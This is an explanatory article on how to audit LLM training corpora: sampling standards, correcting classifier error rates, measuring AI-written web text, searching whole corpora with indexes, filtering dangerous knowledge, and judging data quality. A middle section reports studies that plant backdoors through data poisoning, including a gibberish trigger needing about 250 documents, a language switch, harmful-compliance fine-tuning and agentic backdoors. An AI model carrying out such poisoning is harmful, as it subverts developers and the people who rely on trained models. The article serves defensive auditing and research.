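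Before collecting data from a source, a developer must assess a random sample of it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The 29 risks that define such content include incitement to subvert the state, pornography, age discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. A source can be a domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. After collection, the developer must sample each source again and not train on any that exceeds 5%. The developer must also filter all training data before using it, including data from sources under the limit. Accepted methods include keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.

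The standard sets no minimum size for these source samples, though size makes a large difference. If 8% of a source's content is bad, a sample of 100 documents would still fall at or under the 5% limit 18% of the time. If every domain counts as a source, taking ten documents from each of 40 million domains would produce 400 million documents, which only software could check.

Appendix B of the standard gives reference methods for assessing whether a developer complies:

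| What assessors check | Minimum random selection | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Content, by keywords, classifiers or similar tools | 10% of the data of each type | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The developer's records of its source checks | 10% of the records | No source above 5% collected or used |
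| Collection records for data the developer gathered itself | 1,000 items | All have records |
| Data that others had declared off limits | 100 further items | None found |

The manual test allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 documents. A corpus with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about once in 500 attempts, so a pass is strong evidence that the rate is below 5%. It is weak evidence that the rate is much lower, because a corpus at 4% would pass about half the time. In the running example, 4% of the corpus is 400 million documents. The test also counts all the risks together, so those documents could all be pirated books or all be private records. Some failures can't be detected by reading the documents, since a page from the novelist's book looks the same whether or not the developer had permission to use it.

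The last check in the table has a stricter pass mark but uses a small sample. Even if none of 100 sampled items is off limits, about 3% of the corpus could still be.

For the automated test, a tenth of the running corpus is a billion documents, so chance error is negligible and the result depends almost entirely on the software. A developer can filter the data and later test it with the same classifier. Nearly everything will then pass, including all the bad documents that the classifier missed the first time. CSET, which published the English translation, also says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

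### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Suppose the assessor uses a different classifier, and it flags 2% of the documents, exactly the limit for the automated test. Some of the flags will be false alarms, and the classifier will have missed some bad documents. Sensitivity is the share of bad documents it flags, and specificity is the share of clean documents it leaves alone. The flagged share therefore has two parts:

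flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, this is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. In the running corpus, the classifier would flag 200 million documents, 101 million of them bad and 99 million clean, and would miss about 11 million bad ones.

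If the specificity is 98% instead, false alarms alone would account for every flag, so the numerator and the estimate are both zero. This one-point change in specificity removes 112 million bad documents from the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80%, with specificity back at 99%, only raises the estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%.

At a specificity of 97%, the formula gives an impossible prevalence of minus 1.1%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result means the assumed error rates do not fit the observed share, perhaps because they came from a different population. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model's judgements of whether pairs of review comments are similar, and reports zero when the result is negative. Zero is a sensible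 floor for a prevalence, but a reader who sees only the zero will not know that the error rates did not fit the data.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the property gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms and check it on items drawn in the same way as the main sample.

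The specificity is itself an estimate, usually made from a small set of documents with known answers. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity had been estimated from only 32 people without the virus. A developer that ran its classifier on all ten billion documents would have no sampling error. But if it had measured the 99% specificity on 1,000 clean documents, the estimate of 1.1% would still have a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 1.8%, or 40 million to 180 million documents.

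### How much of the web did AI write?

Detectors of AI-written text are classifiers of this kind, and developers have reason to measure how much of this text their crawlers collect. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used the correction in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* to estimate how many scientific preprints language models had written. They measured the false-alarm rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and assumed that the detector missed almost no AI-written papers. If it missed more than they assumed, the true share is higher than their estimate.

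Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, extended this approach to the whole of Common Crawl. They analysed 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains, taken from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. For each crawl, they sorted domains into six strata by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. They drew up to 20,000 domains across the strata, then random pages within each domain. They took every domain in the most central stratum because it has only about 900. They weighted the results to match the actual make-up of each crawl. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up 42% of captured pages.

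Open Pangram, a detector built by fine-tuning a small language model on labelled human and AI text, scored all the pages. A second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages containing English. A page counted as AI text if a model had written or edited it.

The team set the detectors' thresholds so that they flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. It then tested them on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, so almost every flag had to be a false alarm. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, well above the 1% rate on the benchmark. The false alarms clustered within domains, which suggests that site templates triggered many of them. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022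 pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Common Crawl has no labelled AI pages, so estimates of sensitivity had to come from benchmarks. Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI text in a large English benchmark but only 36% in other languages. Visokay and colleagues left out a benchmark that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have made the detector look more sensitive than it is and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

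A statistical model then estimated the prevalence and the error rates together, allowing the rate of false alarms to vary with language, domain type, centrality and page length. The estimated prevalence for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

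| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The most central domains include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up most of the least central domains. The two least central strata contributed 79% of the increase since late 2021. These differences remain after modelling every group with the same mix of the other characteristics. For example, English-only pages would still be at 32.5% and pages without English at 16.8%.

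The narrow interval for the overall figure understates its uncertainty. A detector could flag more pages in 2026 than in 2021 because there is more AI text or because it raises more false alarms on newer human writing, and the flags alone are not enough to determine which. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. Under different versions of that assumption, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change in the error rates, it rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a pilot that let specificity drift from crawl to crawl, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data were not enough to distinguish this version from the one with a single change.

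Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, so it provides a limited check and the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. The model also does not fully account for the similarity between pages on the same domain, which probably makes the interval too narrow. There seems to be good evidence that a substantial and growing share of the crawl is AI text and that the share is higher on English pages, but the figure of "about a quarter" depends on the assumption about error rates.

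A simpler study of the same archive reached a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls, and it flagged 10% of those from July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors. They also used a different threshold, which the Pew Research Center chose to match the results of a commercial detector. Only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT exceeded it. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their own version of the detector would flag 13 to 19% of all English captures if they included short pages and did not extract the main text. That closes much of the gap, and the different threshold may account for some of the rest.

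Bestvater and colleagues also report that the share is over one-third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so this figure describes recent dated pages, not the web as a whole.

### From the crawl to the corpus

None of these figures gives the share of AI text in a training corpus, because developers discard most of what a crawler collects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a filter for repetitive text kept 45.3% of a pool of web data, and the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a public training corpus, kept 2.1%. Suppose 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. If the filters keep those pages twice as often as others, their share of the corpus will be 39%. If the filters keep them half as often, it will be 14%.

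Filters remove far more of some kinds of machine-made text than others. Some site owners run a program called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the filters of FineWeb, another public corpus, kept only 3.0% of archived maze pages. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one maze page, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. The filters of a code corpus kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, a similar tool, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the code it covered. Fluent chatbot articles have little in common with maze pages, so the 3.0% figure is weak evidence of how many such articles filters keep.

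A corpus that combines many years of crawls will contain a smaller share of AI text than the August 2026 crawl, because much of it dates from before 2022. But a developer may add trillions of synthetic tokens that would not appear in any crawl. A later section covers what can be shown about such text and its effects on training.

A developer who wants to estimate the share of AI text in its own corpus therefore has to sample the finished training mix and remeasure the detector's false positive rate on older pages that passed the same filters. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 2.2% of older English-language pages with 900 to 1,800 characters and 5.9% of longer ones, so a filter that favours long pages would raise the flagged share even if the corpus contained no AI text.

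## Can anyone show that something is absent from a corpus?

Sampling works well for content as common as AI-written text, but badly for content that appears in only a few hundred documents. That many documents can be enough to change how a model behaves.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in a pretraining corpus to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They chose a backdoor that is easy to measure, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through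 the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but did not work with 100. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack did not become much weaker as the models grew, so the share of planted text did not determine its success. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests of a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and when they planted examples in fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

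The running corpus is nearly 40 times larger than the largest one in these experiments, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that size. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

In later experiments, post-training weakened the effect of some planted text but not all of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested posts planted in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two entities. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a harder behaviour and counted a prompt as a success if the trigger worked in any of 32 attempts.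 When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, the success rate rose from 0.2% after pretraining to 20% after post-training. When it made up 0.01% or 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. In the running corpus, even 0.0005% would be about 50,000 documents of average length, so the figure of 250 documents does not hold for every backdoor. Still, there is good evidence that some backdoors need a small number of documents that hardly grows with the corpus, so an auditor can't assume that a large corpus dilutes them.

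### The chance of drawing one

Suppose that 250 planted documents are among the 10 billion in the running corpus. Their share, p, is one in 40 million. By the 3/n rule for a sample with no failures, the number of documents that an auditor must draw for a 95% chance of including at least one is

n ≈ 3 / p = 3 × 40 million = 120 million documents

One full-time reader would need more than 3,000 years to read the documents. A sample of 4,000 documents, the minimum for the manual test in China's standard, would include a planted document about once in 10,000 attempts.

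The reader also has to recognise that the document was planted. A page that turns into gibberish is easy to notice, but the web is full of broken pages, so a reader would have little reason to suspect an attack. Other planted documents could look like ordinary posts.

Only software can check 120 million documents, and an auditor whose software can detect the documents being sought might as well run it on all 10 billion.

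### Searching every document

The running corpus takes up roughly 40 terabytes, at about four characters per token. Scanning all of it for every phrase would be slow, so engineers build an index once and use it for each search.

One kind of index is a suffix array. To build it, a program treats the corpus as a single string of characters. Every position in the string is the start of a suffix, which is the text from that position to the end. The program sorts the positions alphabetically by suffix. Every place where "rye bread" occurs is then in one unbroken stretch of the list, just as all the words that start with "rye" are together in a dictionary. To find the stretch, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether "rye bread" comes before or after that entry, discards the wrong half and repeats. With 40 trillion characters, it needs about 46 steps to find the first match and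 another 46 to find the last. The number of entries from the first to the last is the number of matches. If there are none, the phrase doesn't occur anywhere in the files.

The drawback is size, because there is one position for every character and each takes about five bytes to store. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed alternative called the FM-index, which biologists use to search DNA sequences. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list and replaces the text with a string made up of the character immediately before each sorted suffix. This string compresses well, and the program can rebuild the missing entries and the original text from it.

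A search in an FM-index runs backwards through the phrase. To find "rye", the program starts with the block of suffixes that begin with "e". It counts how many of them have a "y" just before them, which gives it the block that begins with "ye", and then does the same with "r". The size of the last block is the number of matches. The amount of work depends on the length of the phrase, not the text, although a large corpus has to be split into several indexes that the program searches separately.

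Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text, slightly more than the running corpus would take up. This took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and they calculate that 75 such machines would have finished in 19 hours. The index is 20 terabytes, or 44% of the size of the text. Counting the occurrences of a very short phrase took less than 0.4 seconds. For a passage of 1,000 characters, it took 8 seconds in one web crawl and 25 seconds in a larger corpus. Xu and colleagues used the index mainly to look for test questions, which a later section covers.

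With an index like this, the novelist could prove one claim of absence from the opening section, that "no document contains 50 or more consecutive words from her books". She can cut a novel of 100,000 words into 4,000 blocks of 25 words and search for each block. Any run of 50 consecutive words must include at least one complete block, so if none of the blocks occurs in the corpus, no run of 50 words from the novel does either. At ten seconds per search, this would take about 11 hours. If some blocks do occur, she can retrieve the documents and see how far each match extends.

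This result has no sampling error, but it covers only exact copies in the files that the developer indexed. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, and it misses a match if one text has a curly quotation mark where the other has a straight one. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) is more tolerant. It represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and can find passages in which someone has substituted, added or deleted words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It would help the novelist find a lightly edited copy of a chapter, but probably not a summary.

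Searching for a kind of content is harder than searching for a known text. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text that the SwissAI project had prepared for its language model. They used Elasticsearch, a search engine that records which documents contain each word and where it occurs in them. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds on the German text.

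They then searched for slurs from a published dictionary. In parts of a related English dataset, they also searched for obscene words and a ChatGPT-written list of misinformation phrases. The top matches for "vaccines cause autism" included a page claiming that Japanese data prove the link and another that asks whether vaccines cause autism and answers "No". The number of matches is therefore not the number of pages with misinformation. Finding no matches wouldn't show that the claim was absent either, since a page could blame "the jab" for a child's condition without using any of the words on the list.

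A planted backdoor is the worst case for search because the attacker chooses the trigger and the defender doesn't know what to search for. If the defender knew the trigger, a search could find all 250 documents in seconds. The defender could instead look for odd phrases that recur in a few hundred documents, but a web corpus probably contains an enormous number of these, such as product codes and page footers.

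### What a filter leaves behind

A filter uses keywords or a classifier to check every document, so its user does not need to know the exact text it should remove. Developers often cite filtering as evidence that their data is free of dangerous material. The strength of this evidence depends on the filter's sensitivity, which developers usually call recall.

Suppose that 0.1% of the example corpus, or 10 million documents, is hazardous. A filter with 99% recall removes 9.9 million of these and leaves 100,000. That is only 0.001% of the corpus, but it is 400 times the 250 documents planted in the successful attacks by Souly and colleagues. To leave only 250, the filter would need a recall of 99.9975%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that recall would require testing the filter on 120,000 known hazardous documents without a miss. Those test documents would also have to resemble the hazardous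 documents in the corpus, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

Developers more often check the documents that a filter flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. For example, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted to attach moral commentary to harmful documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. To find these documents, they used a classifier that scores each one from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful, which was 4.7% of the total. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

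Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false positives were domain registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. In a second sample of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, Claude rated three as severe. Minder and colleagues point out that the audit did not measure false negatives, because both samples came from the flagged documents.

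Even a tiny error rate among the unchecked documents matters because there are so many of them. If the running corpus had the same proportions, the classifier would rate 100 million documents as severe, of which 2.7 million would be severe, and leave 9.5 billion unflagged. If one in 3,500 of the unflagged documents were severe, the classifier would have missed as many severe documents as it correctly rated.

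The many false alarms do not in themselves weaken a claim of absence. A filter meant to remove nearly all harmful text can use a low threshold, which also removes a lot of harmless text, and Minder and colleagues deliberately chose a threshold that favours coverage. But a filter can raise many false alarms and still miss many harmful pages, for example those in a language it handles badly.

The direct way to count misses is to read documents that the filter passed. In the example with 99% recall, about one in 100,000 of these is hazardous, so readers would find around three in a sample of 300,000. The developer can expect to find more misses by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, but this doesn't help find hazardous documents that the classifier scored as completely safe.

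### Experiments with dangerous knowledge

Two teams in 2025 removed text about dangerous subjects before pretraining and then estimated what remained by testing the models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, gives the more detailed account. The team targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology close to what a weapon-maker would need but not itself dangerous. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such subjects and kept 6,178 terms. The stronger of their two main filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million.

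In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the target documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably removed the vast majority of the target documents. However, the test was easier than the real task, because most of its target documents were scientific papers from the same collection that had supplied the terms, or versions of such papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

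Recall rose from 98.0% to 98.2% on a second test set that added real web pages. The team had taken these pages from documents that the list had already flagged, so the test could not detect pages that the list misses. If the list flagged all of them again, that alone would explain the increase. The filter's recall on ordinary web pages is therefore unknown.

The stronger evidence comes from testing the models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data and gave them questions from a public test of proxy knowledge. Models can often guess the right option in such tests, and choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A separate "cloze" version doesn't present the options together. The program measures the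 probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on text that language models had written in answer to harmless and harmful exam questions. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. But when they used it as the second step in filtering the real data, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial test documents were too different from real ones. They chose a smaller classifier,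 which had scored 0.94, and confirmed by hand that a sample of the documents it flagged were harmful.

| Experiment | Test | Unfiltered data | Filtered data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, stronger filter | Multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, stronger filter | Cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | About 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% |

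Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction, because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The remaining lead could come from harmful documents that the filter missed, from harmless science that helps with the same questions, or from tricks for guessing. Scores on most tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly, and O'Brien and colleagues also found little or no loss of general knowledge.

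O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did no better than guessing on the cloze test. They also checked whether the knowledge was present but suppressed. Developers can train a finished model to suppress a subject, but when the team fine-tuned such models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the knowledge quickly came back. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models at all. The filtered models even resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects. They could, however, use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

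A model that has this much trouble relearning a subject probably never learned much of it, so the result is good evidence that the remaining text taught the model few of the tested facts. The result is much weaker evidence about how many documents remain, because a model of this size may need to see a fact many times before it can recall it, and a larger model might learn more from the same text.

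*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that filters individual tokens, with medicine as the unwanted subject. The filter slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and by more for larger models. This factor is a useful measure of a filter's effect, but it too describes what the model learned, not what the corpus contains.

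### Which claims can be defended?

The developer of the running corpus can search a specified set of files to show that an exact passage does not occur in them. Anyone with access to the files can repeat the search.

The developer can also defend a claim that something is rare, which is enough when the harm depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse their models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of that share. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found something similar for image generators. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 8 million and one of 1 million, and tested both models mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe images. The model trained on the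 larger dataset produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, and the other did so 26.2% of the time. For harms like these, a filter that removes most of the bad material helps a lot even if thousands of documents remain. A low share is much less reassuring about backdoors, where the number of documents seems to matter more.

"The corpus contains no dangerous biology" is not a claim that anyone can currently defend for web-scale data. Using the results of O'Brien and colleagues, a developer could defend this one instead:

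*We removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms. This rule caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, most of which were scientific papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. A model trained on the remaining text did no better than guessing on 1,076 questions about the subject.*

Even a perfect filter would not show that the model is safe. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that their classifier considered unsafe, the model still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered this only to 13.6%. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that complete filtering makes a model independent of the particular data removed, but that the safe data can still support the harmful task. Harm can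 also depend on the mixture of documents rather than on any single one. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean examples strengthened the effect of poisoned ones.

For backdoors with unknown triggers, a developer can only say which attacks it looked for and how likely it was to find them. It could estimate that likelihood by adding a few thousand known examples to a copy of the data and counting how many its checks catch. If they caught 95%, that would be a fair estimate of recall for similar attacks, but an attacker has good reason to use a different kind.

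## What would show that a corpus is of good quality?

Developers discard far more text for being poor than for being dangerous, and they often call what is left "high-quality". This can mean that the text itself is good, for example that it is accurate, readable and free of duplicates. It can also mean that the text resembles a reference collection the developer trusts, such as an encyclopedia, or that a model trained on the text does well on some set of tests. The rye bread recipe could be accurate and clearly written without resembling an encyclopedia article or improving a model's score on a science exam.

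### Asking people to judge the text

One example claim in the opening section was that a subject expert would find no serious error in at least 90% of the web pages. A sample can test this directly. If experts checked 1,000 random pages and found serious errors in 80 of them, the true error rate would probably be between 6.3% and 9.7%, which supports the claim. Finding the experts is the hard part, because 1,000 random pages might cover subjects as different as tax law, knitting and football transfers.

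The raters also need to agree with one another, which seems to depend on how specific the question is. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, three researchers checked 322 documents for particular faults, such as broken logic or a false factual claim. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) asked two students the vaguer question of whether they would remove a given sentence from training data. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most answers were "keep", so the agreement beyond chance was only 0.46.

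Reading samples from a corpus can reveal failures that counting its documents does not, such as a language that is counted as covered when its corpus has no usable text. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) read samples from 205 single-language corpora in five public collections and found that at least 15 had no usable text.

### Scoring every document

Developers train classifiers to score a whole corpus. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method. The developer picks a small reference set of good text and an equal number of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developer keeps the top few per cent.

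It is natural to assume that the selected pages resemble the reference set, but this is only partly true. For a perfect classifier, the score of a document is

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

where p(reference) and p(web) are the probabilities of finding that document in each collection. A page can therefore get a high score by being typical of the reference set or by being unusual for the web. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly selected text, the models generally improved on school science questions. But with several reference sets, the strictest selection produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

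In another experiment, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web pages selected using it scored 53.8%. They conclude that such filters work mainly by removing bad text and that the filters' scores are not a general measure of quality. If the scores were a general measure, training on higher-scoring text should also make a model better at predicting lower-scoring text. This mostly held when the researchers made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked text by classifier score.

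Other classifiers are trained on a language model's ratings. To build FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 selection from the FineWeb corpus, the developers had Llama 3 70B rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. The smaller model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, about half of an average document in the running corpus. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3.

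*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on style. A language model rewrote 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, and the average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With this classifier and two similar ones, roughly 5 to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the threshold of 3. Some of the increase may be deserved, since rewriting can also make a muddled page clearer.

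The ratings that these classifiers imitate may also be too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Text with a low quality score can still be useful. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) took web text from just below the top quality tier and applied a second filter that kept 10.3% of it. Compared with models trained on the top tier, models trained on this filtered text had a prediction error 10.9% lower on a mathematics test and 13.7% lower on two coding tests.

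### Comparing corpora by training on them

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to train the same model on different data and compare the results. FineWeb and DataComp-LM, the 2024 project that produced the DCLM corpora, both used such comparisons to choose their filters.

Suppose that the developer of the running corpus has two filters and wants to know which one gives better training data. The developer first fixes the model's design and size, the tokenizer, and the number of training tokens, so that only the data differs. A model with a billion parameters would be typical, trained on 100 billion tokens, or 1% of the running corpus. The developer then draws that much text at random from each filter's output, trains one model on each sample, and gives both models the same tests, chosen in advance.

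The last step is to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change the model's starting weights and the order of the data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) found that the scores of otherwise identical billion-parameter models could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the developer trains only one model per filter, the difference between two filters' scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points on one test could easily be chance. Training three models per filter would reduce this to 1.6 points. Averaging over many tests usually reduces the noise further.

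Developers also use training comparisons for languages other than English. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) notes that FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages but has no educational scores for them. The researchers built classifiers for Portuguese and tested the resulting text by continuing the training of an English model on it. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports training billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of filtered FineWeb2 text. The strictest filter left so little Arabic that the researchers had to repeat it ten times. Training comparisons show which filter to use, but not whether a particular language's files contain usable text, so developers still need to read the text as Kreutzer and colleagues did.

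### Do small comparisons predict large ones?

Developers normally choose data for a large model by comparing corpora on much smaller ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether this works by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds for each combination. They then checked how often small models picked the better corpus of a pair, meaning the one that gave billion-parameter models the higher average score on ten tests. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the computing power of the largest models, were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

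Reliability varied greatly by test. Very small models could predict the ranking on easy science questions, but on one reading test hardly any models smaller than the full-sized ones helped. For two coding tests that were too hard for small models, Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it solved the problem. This raised the accuracy of the predictions from little better than chance to 80%, but the same change did not help with mathematics.

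Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended this idea by measuring how well small models predict each token of an expert's written solution, giving more weight to the informative tokens. This method ranked the same 25 corpora as accurately as ordinary testing, with about one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

The training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it on a model with 125 million parameters. DCLM did better at one learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and worse at a slightly higher one. A developer who tried to be fair by using the same settings for both corpora could have chosen either. Wang and colleagues recommend training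 the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 corpora, this raised the correlation between the small models' ranking and that of carefully tuned billion-parameter models above 0.95.

All three of these studies treat a model of about a billion parameters as the large one. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) ranks corpora for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters and calls further comparisons at larger sizes prohibitively expensive. *FLUX* (2026) introduces a dataset of the same name and reports that FLUX, DCLM and FineWeb finished in the same order on average at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. On the easy science questions, however, FLUX led DCLM by 2.1 points at the smallest size and trailed it by 1.5 points at 1 billion, though differences of this size could be due to chance. None of these experiments used a model close to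 the size of a leading one, so the evidence that rankings hold at that scale is weak.

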